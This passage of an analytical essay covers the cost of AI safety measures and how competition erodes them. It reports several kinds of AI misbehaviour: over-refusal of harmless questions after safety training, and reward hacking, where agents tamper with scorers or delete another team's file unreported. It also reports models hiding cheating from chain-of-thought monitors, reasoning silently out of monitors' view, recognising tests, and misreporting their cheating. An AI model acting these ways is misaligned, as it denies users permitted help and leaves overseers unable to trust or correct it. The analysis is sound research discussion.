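- A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a raw model into one that is safe enough to release.

Leike suggests measuring the performance tax as the extra computing a safer model needs to match the performance of a less safe one. The tax is 100% if the safer model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, and 10% if it needs a second attempt at only one question in ten.

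OpenAI measured the alignment tax early on with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that it built by training GPT-3 on people's judgments of its answers. The first version scored lower than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in removed most of the loss. Leike roughly guessed that the whole project cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The process took about nine months at first, and about three once OpenAI could reuse its data and code.

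Customers nevertheless preferred the safer model. A raw language model only continues the text it is given, so people find it hard to use. When OpenAI asked people to compare answers, they preferred those from a small InstructGPT model to those from the full GPT-3, which was about 135 times larger. The performance tax was therefore negative for most purposes. By the time Leike wrote, DeepMind and Anthropic were training their own assistants in similar ways, although no law required it.

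Developers will adopt a remedy that has a negative tax, but a remedy has one only where safety and usefulness overlap. People who rate answers reward the qualities they can see, and they can't see how rarely a model causes a disaster. They may even reward a fault, as when thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter its users. Safeguards that restrict what a model will do can also put customers off. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that interfered with some legitimate uses, and two rivals with fewer safeguards, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, became more popular. Leike points out that the products also differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not have been the reason.

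### Reasoning lost to safety training

Researchers found a much larger performance tax in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model that gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful questions, and trained it on 1,000 examples of refusals. When the examples were short, flat refusals, harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the underlying model had scored before it was trained to reason. Examples with long written reasoning lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time.

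The development tax was tiny, since each training run took 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end chips. A method can therefore require little money and time but still reduce performance too much, and it can also fail to make a model safer. When Huang and colleagues trained another model, LIMO32B, on the long examples, its accuracy on a science test fell by 8 points and its harmful answers became slightly more common.

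Later research reduced the tax. Huang and colleagues had noticed that one model lost very little reasoning accuracy when its safety examples came from a closely related model, and guessed that models lose less when trained on data that resembles their own writing. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this guess. Its method rewrites the safety examples in the style of the model being trained, which improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with one set of examples and 21.2% with another, compared with ordinary training.

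Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) went further in *SAVeR²*. Each step of training nudges a model's internal numbers in some direction. Let s be the direction that most improves safety and r the direction that most improves reasoning. If the two conflict, which means that s · r is negative, the method replaces s with

s′ = s − (s · r / r · r) r

This removes the part of the safety step that would undo reasoning and keeps the rest. For example, if r is (1, 0) and s is (−1, 2), then s′ is (0, 2). The guarantee is approximate because training takes steps of finite size and small losses can build up.

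The table compares reasoning scores before and after safety training. The first two rows come from Huang and colleagues and the rest from Sun and colleagues. The two groups used different tests, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Model | Safety training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | Short refusals | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| s1.1-32B | Refusals with long reasoning | 63.4 | 56.3 |
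| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SAVeR² | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SAVeR² | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | SAVeR² | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B), general knowledge only | SAVeR² | 86.6 | 85.3 |

The gains in the table are too small to count as good evidence of a negative tax. One of the five tests behind the averages has only 30 questions, and one extra correct answer on it accounts for nearly half of the smallest model's gain. The averages also hide a 6-point drop in the 7B model's score on one of the two coding tests.

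Wrongly refused tasks are the larger part of the tax. On harmless questions that look harmful, the 7B model refused 4.7% of the time before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. Extra training on harmless questions reduced this to 22.3% but slightly weakened the model's safety scores. Judging by its safety scores, the version in the table is the one that refused 47.7%. Ordinary customers seldom ask such questions, so they would see far fewer refusals, but a test of mathematics or coding would not detect this part of the tax.

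Most of these experiments concern harmful requests, so they are better evidence about the alignment tax of preventing misuse than of preventing accidents. Research can lower the tax of preventing accidents too, as Anthropic's training on ethical advice did.

### The 54% threshold

The two-developer game shows exactly how small the tax must be before competing developers will run the test. Let q be the chance that a developer who skips the test beats one who runs it, which was 80% in the original example. Everything else stays the same, including the 2% risk of disaster with a test and the 10% risk without one.

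If the rival tests, testing is worth 49, as before, and skipping is worth q × 0.90 × 100 = 90q. Testing is the better choice if

q < 49/90, or about 54.4%

If the rival skips, testing is worth (1 − q) × 0.98 × 100 = 98(1 − q) and skipping is worth 45. Testing is the better choice if

q < 1 − 45/98, or about 54.1%

When q is below 54.1%, each developer does better by testing whatever its rival does, so both test. When q is above 54.4%, both skip testing. Between those figures, each does best by making the same choice as the other.

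The limit is so close to 50% because the test removes only 8 percentage points of risk. If skipping the test raised the risk of disaster to 50%, both developers would test as long as q was below about 74%. If skipping it raised the risk to only 4%, the limit would be about 51%. Developers will therefore accept a large alignment tax only when it helps them avoid a large danger to themselves.

Suppose the test takes ten weeks and each week of head start adds 3 percentage points to a developer's chance of winning, so q is the original 80%. If researchers shorten the test to two weeks, q falls to 56% and both developers still skip it. If they shorten it to one week, q falls to 53%, both developers run it, and the risk of disaster drops from 10% to 2%.

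This is the best case for purely technical remedies, because adoption goes from zero to 100% without a law, a lawsuit or an agreement. In the same game, even a perfect test would go unused if it took ten weeks, so research on making tests faster can be worth more than research on making them more accurate. Adoption jumps all at once because the game's two developers are identical. In a real industry, some companies have more to lose than others, so each reduction in the tax would probably lead a few more of them to adopt the test.

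A close race can lead developers to skip even a short test. If each week of head start is worth 5 points instead of 3, the same arithmetic gives q = 55% for the one-week test, and both developers skip it. Leike thought a performance tax of just 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who reach a model through a programming interface can easily switch. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax some safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without them, which also suggests that the tax a company will accept depends on what its rivals accept.

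### The rising price of readable reasoning

Cheaper methods help only if they improve faster than the problem grows. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model of this race by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author. Developers in the model divide their spending between safety and performance, and safety can become more expensive as performance rises. If the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes them safer only when an equal increase in both kinds of spending raises safety more than performance. If safety becomes expensive fast enough as performance rises, cheaper computing makes the race more dangerous.

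Keeping a model's reasoning readable is one case where the alignment tax can grow. Early reasoning models had to write out their steps to solve hard problems, so developers that wanted good answers also got a record they could monitor at almost no extra expense. The main drawback was that long reasoning made models slower and more expensive to run. Researchers have had some success in making them faster and cheaper. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that models trained to reason more briefly still mostly revealed what had influenced their answers, and that any loss depended on how heavily the training had compressed their reasoning.

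OpenAI researchers have used the term "monitorability tax" for two other trade-offs. In *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025), it meant forgoing the benefits of rewarding a model for reasoning that looked innocent. This training made the model more capable and better behaved at first, but too much of it taught the model to hide its cheating. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the term meant using a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model can be almost as capable and much easier to monitor, but it needs more computation. OpenAI described the loss of capability as small and did not consider the extra time.

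The monitor also costs money to run. If it reads everything and costs a tenth as much to run as the model it watches, it adds 10% to the bill. Better detection costs more, because OpenAI found that larger monitors, and monitors that reason for longer, generally catch more. OpenAI also got more information out of its models by asking them follow-up questions after they had answered. A developer could save money by asking these only when something looks wrong.

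By late 2026 the larger problem was that models could do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in UK AISI's tests GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and to some changes in how developers build models. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with pretraining. These are among the improvements that make models more capable in general, so a developer that wanted to keep its models' reasoning as readable as before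 might have to give up some of them, and the loss would grow with each generation of models.

OpenAI released Astra even though it acknowledged in the system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that the model's reasoning was less monitorable than that of earlier models. The company's leaders understood the issue, since its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). But it is unclear what OpenAI would have had to give up to make Astra more readable, so the release doesn't show how large a tax the company was unwilling to pay.

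Research may reduce the alignment tax again. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its answer. This made reasoning easier to monitor in three models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and in models they had not altered. Because the method doesn't reward the model for satisfying a monitor, it avoids the training pressure that taught OpenAI's models to hide their cheating. It is not yet known whether the method works on a model as capable as Astra, which can solve many problems without writing out any reasoning.

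Developers also have a selfish reason to accept this tax. According to Kahn, Pachocki expects AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". If a company would really hold back a model it couldn't monitor, readable reasoning would help it move faster, which could offset the tax. If the company would release the model anyway, as a company in a close race might, it would bear the tax without gaining that speed.

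### Why delay is harder to remove

A developer can often make up for lost performance by spending more on computing, but spending more can't always prevent delays. Leike lists the steps behind a model like InstructGPT, which include collecting examples, training on them, collecting people's comparisons of answers, training again and evaluating the result. Each step depends on the one before and usually needs some debugging. OpenAI saved months by reusing earlier work, but Leike warned that this saving would not last. Once models do work that people struggle to judge, developers will have to build and debug new methods, such as using AI to help judge it.

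Leike also describes a case where a performance tax hardly matters but delay still does. A company that uses AI to do its safety research isn't selling that AI, so it can afford to use a safer but much less efficient system. If the research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax raises that to only 11%. But if the research takes too long, the next model will be ready before the safety work is, and the company will have to choose between waiting and going ahead without it.

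Testing has a similar limit, because more computers can't shorten a task that takes an AI agent a week. In the closer of the two races above, even one week is too long.

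## When safer technology leads developers to take more risk

A developer that adopts a better safety method can change nothing else and have lower risk. It can also use the improvement to release its next model sooner or give its AI more dangerous jobs. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation, and the share of the safety gain lost this way is called the offset.

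### Seatbelts and racing cars

Seatbelts are the familiar example. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who feel safer take more risks, such as driving faster or in worse weather. *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, an early study of American rules, found evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

Later research on seatbelts found little sign of this. Belts protect the people inside a car but not pedestrians or cyclists, so if belts made drivers reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists would die after a state made belts compulsory. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found no significant support for the theory, although it also found that belts saved fewer lives than the US government's road-safety agency had estimated.

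Anderson, Liang and Sabia repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022). Deaths among people in cars fell by 5% to 9% where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists hardly changed in most of their calculations. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four calculations showed more of these deaths in states that had tightened an existing law. So the offset for ordinary drivers seems small and may be zero.

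Racing drivers can win a prize by going faster, so they have more to gain from speeding than ordinary drivers, who save only a few minutes. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found strong evidence that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, became more reckless as their cars became safer. Sobel and Nesbit estimated that making cars 10% safer led to 2% more reckless driving, as quoted in Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). If injuries rise in proportion to recklessness, they would fall by about 8.2% instead of 10%, so the extra recklessness would cancel 18% of the safety gain. In Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), Sobel described the result as more accidents but fewer injuries.

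Formula One drivers may have completely offset safety changes by taking more risk. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* (2011) estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The estimated response was larger when the analysis covered only changes in how likely a crash was to kill the driver.

These studies suggest that people give up more of a safety gain when they compete. But professional racing drivers may be unusually willing to take risks, and a decade of one sport is a small sample.

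The offset appears much smaller in the £2 race run by Fernández Domingos and Han. Participants made unsafe choices only slightly more often, 64% of the time instead of 56%, when the maximum risk of a setback was 10% instead of 60%. If winners behaved like participants in general, the average risk fell from about 34% to 6.4%. It would have fallen to 5.6% if behaviour had stayed the same, so riskier choices offset only about 3% of the potential reduction. Participants had little room to offset more, because even a player who always chose unsafe development faced a risk of only 10%.

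### How competition can use up a safety discovery

Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and three colleagues built a model of risk compensation among AI developers. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, introduces the model with a hypothetical case in its *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. GovAI imagines that researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and tell every company and government. It then asks why, several years later, the systems that companies deploy are still as risky as before.

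Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains the answer with a curve showing the best performance a developer can achieve at each level of safety. A developer that accepts more risk gets a more capable system if no disaster happens. A safety discovery shifts the curve, so that any given level of performance carries less risk than before. But a developer that wants to beat its rivals may respond by increasing performance until the added risk cancels out the safety gain.

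A simple game, much cruder than their model, shows how this can happen. Two equal developers each choose a level of performance, p. A developer's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. Each unit of performance adds an amount a to the winner's risk of a disaster, which would destroy the prize. The first developer's expected share of the prize is therefore

p₁ / (p₁ + p₂) × (1 − a p₁)

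Suppose both start at the same performance. If one of them raises its performance by 1%, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5%, from 50% to 50.25%. Its chance of avoiding disaster falls by about ap / (1 − ap) percent. The developer stops when the two effects are equal:

ap / (1 − ap) = 1/2, which gives ap = 1/3

The risk of disaster is ap, where a is the risk that each unit of performance adds and p is performance. This risk is one in three whatever the value of a. If a discovery halves a, both developers double their performance, so the risk stays the same and neither gains an advantage over the other.

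The result changes if developers reach a performance boundary, beyond which extra performance is too expensive to be practical. The table compares the game with no boundary and with a boundary at 50 units.

| Risk added by each unit | Performance, no boundary | Disaster risk, no boundary | Disaster risk, boundary at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 33 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 points | 67 | 33% | 25% |
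| 0.25 points | 133 | 33% | 12.5% |

With the boundary, the first discovery lowers the risk from 33% to 25%, half the reduction it would have achieved if performance had stayed the same. The developers are then at the boundary and can't use the next discovery to raise performance further, so that discovery halves the risk. Modeling Cooperation describes the same pattern in the full model, where small safety improvements may achieve nothing until developers reach the boundary.

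Safety research can therefore be most useful when companies care least about safety. Reckless companies already push performance as far as they can, while cautious ones have held back and can give up part of a safety gain for more performance. If safety research also helps companies build more capable systems, reckless companies can push performance further and some risk compensation returns, though probably less than among cautious companies.

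The size of the offset also depends on how the discovery reduces risk. In the game, halving the risk of every unit of performance does not lower the total risk. If a discovery instead removes 9 percentage points of risk at every level of performance, the total risk falls by 6 points, from about 33% to 27%, so the offset is one third.

Uncertainty about who will win can make a race safer without reducing the offset. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that even developers who know they are close won't race dangerously if the outcome is uncertain enough, because cutting safety then improves their chances too little. In the simple game, if a developer's odds depended on the fourth root of its performance, for example, luck would matter more and the risk would be 11% instead of 33%. But halving a would still leave the risk at 11%.

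In some versions of the model by Trager and colleagues, a safety improvement increases the risk to everyone. This happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation calls both assumptions quite restrictive and considers the result highly unlikely in practice.

In the simple game, risk can rise if the odds of winning depend on the absolute gap in performance instead of the ratio. With one such formula, a safety discovery that halves *a* raises the risk from 20% to 60%. But this happens only because both developers increase their performance sixfold and the discovery still works at that level. The result would not hold if a developer had limited computing power or if the safety method failed on much more capable models.

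The trade-off between safety and performance also differs between products. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) measures it with a number, θ. If safety spending stays the same, a 1% increase in performance reduces the odds of avoiding a disaster by about θ percent. When θ is close to zero, developers can compete on performance without giving up much safety. Jensen and colleagues suggest θ may be close to zero for self-driving cars, because customers are unlikely to buy one unless it is both capable and safe.

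They expect a trade-off, however, when a company decides where the car may drive itself. Suppose better software halves the crash rate on highways, and the company responds by letting its cars use city streets as well. Customers get a more useful car, but the total number of crashes may not fall. Taking more risk can be a sensible use of a safety gain when the people who benefit also bear the danger. It is harder to defend when the harm falls on people other than the one who chose the risk, which is called an externality.

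### Technologies that rivals have not yet deployed

A safety improvement can also lead competitors to use a technology that they had considered too dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when competing states deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. They found that if the competitors aren't yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will reduce or reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer.

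Suppose two states have an autonomous weapon with a 20% chance of starting a war by accident, so neither will deploy it. Researchers cut the chance to 5%, and both states decide that the weapon is now worth deploying. The weapon is safer, but the risk of an accidental war has risen from zero. This is close to David Krueger's worry that partly successful alignment research makes untrustworthy AI useful enough to deploy.

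Stafford and colleagues found that when two rival states are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one is far behind, the weaker state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. When they are very hostile and the weaker state is fairly close behind, it cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage. Helping it catch up in that case lowers the shared risk, because it no longer needs to gamble.

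Safety research therefore seems more likely to reduce risk among bitter rivals who already use dangerous technology than among cautious rivals who don't. Bitter rivals start with a higher risk, so this doesn't make hostility desirable.

### Three labs and a 75% risk

Gan calculated an offset for frontier AI from a model of three labs racing through a "takeoff period". The period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to split the rest between serving customers and capability research.

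The hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe, has two sources. Using a model at a given level of capability is dangerous for as long as the use continues, and training a more capable model adds danger with each step. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which multiplies both dangers by e^(−S). A year of research at the standard rate adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. A lab that slows down reaches the most dangerous levels with more knowledge but also spends more time at each level.

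A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe happens, the labs compete for a prize worth half of the industry's total value. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5, so a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are tied has a 55% chance of winning the prize.

Gan then works out how much safety a month of delay must buy before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, nobody loses ground by waiting. The only loss is that profits arrive later, which Gan counts as 0.25% a month, so delay is worthwhile if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.0025. For a racing lab the threshold is

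3 × 0.25% + 7.5% = 8.25%

The 0.25% triples to 0.75% because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds to the industry. The other 7.5% comes from the better chance of winning the prize. Racing labs therefore accept a month of delay only if it adds 33 times as much safety as they would need under a common rule. They put 50% of their computing into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they nearly stop capability research, take 69 months and run a 6% risk.

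The offset appears when safety research becomes more productive. Gan calls the knowledge gained in a month the safety yield, and the table shows the effects of a higher yield.

| Safety yield compared with baseline | Risk if labs keep the same speed | Research share labs choose | Risk at the speed they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% |
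| 2 | 32% | 95% | 44% |

A 25% higher yield would cut the risk by 12 points if labs kept the same speed, but it cuts the risk by only 9 because they speed up. Across the three higher yields, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. When the yield is doubled, labs have no computing left to move into capability research, a limit much like the performance boundary.

Labs speed up because better safety research leaves less danger ahead, so another month of waiting removes less of it. But if the research starts from a low enough level, improving it can make labs slow down, which reduces risk by more than the direct effect of the research. If the yield is only three quarters of the baseline, knowledge builds up so slowly that waiting hardly helps, and labs race at the 95% limit with a risk of 89%. Raising the yield to the baseline would lower the risk to about 81% if they kept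 racing at that speed, but they slow down and the risk falls to 75%.

Spending more on safety research has a similar effect to making that research more productive. If every lab had to put 25% of its computing into safety instead of 5%, the risk under racing would fall to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety spending. In the model, an agreement that raised safety effort without limiting speed, as the White House accord of September 2026 might, would lower the risk but not slow the race.

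If one lab alone cuts its capability research to the level the common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing. The risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the rule would achieve.

### What the 75% scenario assumes

All these figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as a scenario, not as estimates. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend 50% of their computing on capability research and then chose the strength of the competition to produce that share, so the model can't show that real labs race this hard.

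If racing carries a 25% risk, rather than the 75% in the main scenario, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. This is a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main scenario. A racing lab's threshold for accepting a month of delay is then about seven times the common rule's, compared with 33 times in the main scenario. The offset of 26% to 34% comes from the main scenario and may not apply here.

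Competition for the prize also explains less of the gap between racing and a common rule at the lower risk (44%) than at the higher one (65%). Gan calculated these shares by comparing racing with two hypothetical cases, one in which speed no longer helps a lab win the prize and one in which each lab takes into account all the hazard it adds. Each share is an average over the two possible orders of making these changes.

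The racing risk also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, and a head start gave the same advantage, the risk would fall from 75% to 49%.

Delay helps only if safety knowledge grows over time. Without that growth, it would only expose people to dangerous AI models for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. The model also keeps safety's share of computing fixed when the yield of safety research changes. A real lab might respond to more productive safety research by giving it less computing, which would increase the offset. And each lab chooses one research share for the whole period, so it can't slow down after seeing that it has a large lead.

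### How to measure the offset at real developers

In most of these cases, extra risk-taking offsets only part of the safety gain, so better safety research still reduces risk. With an offset of 26%, Gan's 25% improvement in yield lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 12% of its original level instead of 16%. Formula One suggests that a complete offset is possible, but it is a poor default assumption for AI.

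None of these figures comes from AI companies, and there is little public evidence about those companies. Jakub Pachocki's prediction about monitoring and the pace of AI progress implies some risk compensation, but we can't tell from it how much of the safety gain OpenAI would offset by taking more risk.

To measure whether safeguards lead developers to take more risk, researchers would need to know when each company adopted a safeguard and what the company changed afterwards. Useful records would include the time between training and release, the access staff gave to AI agents, and how the company divided its computing between capability and safety research. Researchers would also need the number of accidents, both in total and per task. A safeguard could make each task safer while total accidents rose because people used the system for many more tasks.

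Companies adopt safeguards at different times, as American states did with seatbelt laws. Researchers could compare companies that had just adopted a safeguard with companies that hadn't, to help separate the safeguard's effect from the general improvement in models.

They could also adapt the test that used pedestrian deaths. Suppose a company installs a monitor that catches agents deleting data, and then gives those agents access to more of its systems. If the company is taking more risk, accidents that the monitor can't catch, such as agents leaking passwords, should become more common there than at companies without the monitor. OpenAI's decision to monitor all its reinforcement learning runs after the Hugging Face attack would be a good case to study, but the records are internal to OpenAI.

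## Whether customers' demand for reliable products is enough

In the races described so far, the winning developer gets the prize unless a disaster follows. In practice the money comes from customers, who may not want a product that fails. If a company would lose more sales from faults than it would gain by releasing early, it has a reason to pay for testing and accident research even if no law requires it.

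A standard argument in the economics of product safety is that customers' demand gives companies a reason to make their products safe. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain that buyers who know how safe a product is and prefer safer ones will refuse an unsafe product or pay less for it. The maker's reputation also suffers. If companies and buyers both knew exactly how much harm to expect, companies would spend as much on safety as is best for society.

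*AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, applies the argument to AI. They argue that organisations try a new system on unimportant work first and never give more responsibility to one that makes serious mistakes there. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense", they write, so they expect market forces to be the main thing that keeps people in control of AI.

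Narayanan and Kapoor don't think the market is always enough, and they want regulation to fill the gaps. Their analysis excludes military AI. They point out that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, for example among steamboat operators, mines and meatpackers. Those companies could leave other people to bear the harm, and customers found it hard to judge how safe a product was.

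For customers to make developers careful, four things have to be true:

- Buyers can see how reliable a product is.
- Failures happen often enough for buyers to learn from them.
- The buyer suffers the harm when the product fails.
- Buyers can easily switch to a more reliable product, and want to.

### How likely discovery has to be

The two-developer game can include customers. Let d be the chance that they find out a developer skipped its safety test and refuse to buy from it, which costs it the whole prize. If the rival tests, skipping is now worth 72(1 − d) instead of 72, and testing is still worth 49. Testing is the better choice if

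d > 1 − 49/72, or about 32%

If the rival skips the test too, the answer depends on where disappointed customers go. If they buy nothing, testing is worth 19.6 and skipping is worth 45(1 − d), so d has to exceed 56%. If they buy from the other developer instead, a developer that tests gains 78.4d from customers who leave its careless rival. Two careless developers can also pick up each other's customers, which makes skipping worth 45(1 − d²). Testing is then the better choice if

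19.6 + 78.4d > 45(1 − d²), or d above about 28%

| Chance of discovery needed | Customers buy nothing | Customers switch to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rival tests | 32% | 32% |
| Rival skips | 56% | 28% |

If customers can switch, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to make each developer test regardless of what the other does, compared with 56% if customers can't switch.

The game already assumes that a disaster destroys the prize, so discovery here means that customers learn about the skipped test some other way, such as from a journalist, an employee or an independent tester. They then have to care. Newspapers reported on OpenAI's short safety tests in July 2024 and April 2025, and about 500 million people were still using ChatGPT each week in late April 2025. Some customers may have left or stayed away because of the reports, but evidently most did not.

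*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a longer race, the forerunner of the £2 experiment. Two developers share the income from their current products in every round, and whoever completes the last round first wins a large prize. As in the experiment, an unsafe developer moves faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. It may also be found out in any round. Cimpeanu and colleagues, who use the same model, interpret this as customers not adopting its products because of safety concerns. The developer then earns nothing in that round, while a safe rival collects all the income.

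Discovery matters a great deal in a long race and hardly at all in a short one. In the main example, each round's income is 4, safety costs 1, unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is 10,000. If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so developers live on their current sales. The payoffs in Han and colleagues give the chance of discovery per round above which safe development spreads more easily than unsafe development:

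| Risk of a setback for a developer that is always unsafe | Chance of discovery needed in a long race |
|---|---|
| 0% | 49% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 60% | 5% |

Customers can therefore make developers careful even when they have nothing to fear from a setback. But if the race lasts only 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 points per round, so losing a few points of income makes little difference. With a 60% risk of a setback, a developer competing against a safe rival averages 60 points per round by being unsafe and 51 by being safe, even if customers detect its unsafe behavior in every round.

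The short race is so dangerous partly because discovery never stops a developer from winning the final prize. That assumption is too lenient, since a company that loses its customers also loses money it needs to keep racing, although investors may replace that money. In the two-developer game, by contrast, a developer loses everything on discovery. Most real cases probably lie between the two. A company that expects to sell software for decades has good reason to worry about losing customers, much more than one that expects to build superintelligence in two years.

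### What buyers can see

Until recently, someone choosing an AI agent had little independent evidence about how often it cheats. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers' own tests. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its tests, partly to help businesses judge the risks of using particular models.

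One of these tests measures reward hacking in 25 scenarios, where an agent might tamper with the program that scores it or cross a boundary it should respect. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table gives rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Faisal and InternetUA, and the chance that a buyer who tried ten such tasks would see no cheating, assuming the tasks are independent.

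| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Chance of no cheating in ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 13% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% | 0.08% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 0.005% |

A buyer who can recognise cheating would almost certainly catch the two worst models within ten tasks. Telling Astra from Fable would take far more tasks, even though Fable cheated five times as often. Knowing which company made a model also doesn't help much, since the cheating rates of Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

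The spread is evidence against the idea that competition has already forced every developer to make reliable agents, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that the market has only begun to sort good agents from bad ones. The seven best results are all from OpenAI and Anthropic, which could mean that the two companies are responding to their customers or that they have better researchers. The lowest rates may also make the models look more reliable than they are. An earlier version of Astra showed signs of recognising Apollo's tests in about half of samples, and a model that recognises Gray Swan's scenarios could behave better in them than it does in real use.

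Buyers also have to notice the cheating, which is hard when it is meant to look like success. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The person who gave it the task would have seen only the extra space.

Customers can't rely on an agent to tell them whether it cheated. UK AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged what they had done, they often said it was allowed. The institute thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

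User complaints give some idea of which failures users notice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. Nobody has verified the reports, and an AI model sorted them into categories that can overlap. About 43% describe an agent doing more than its user wanted and 17% describe destructive actions, but only 6% describe reward hacking. Users may report reward hacking less often because it is rarer, or because a rigged test is harder to spot than a deleted folder.

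The same collection casts some doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people won't trust a system with important work until it has proved reliable. In 121 of the reports (3.4%), the harm was severe, defined as irreversible or critical. If even some of those reports are accurate, people are giving agents access to things whose loss would do serious harm. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly, and AI has spread fast so far. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and that people had adopted AI faster than the personal computer. Much of this use is casual, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about consequential tasks.

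Developers sometimes don't know how reliable their products are either. Askell and colleagues point out that a company that is misinformed about its own product won't invest as much in safety as its customers want. For instance, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic.

### Robotaxis and the learning problem

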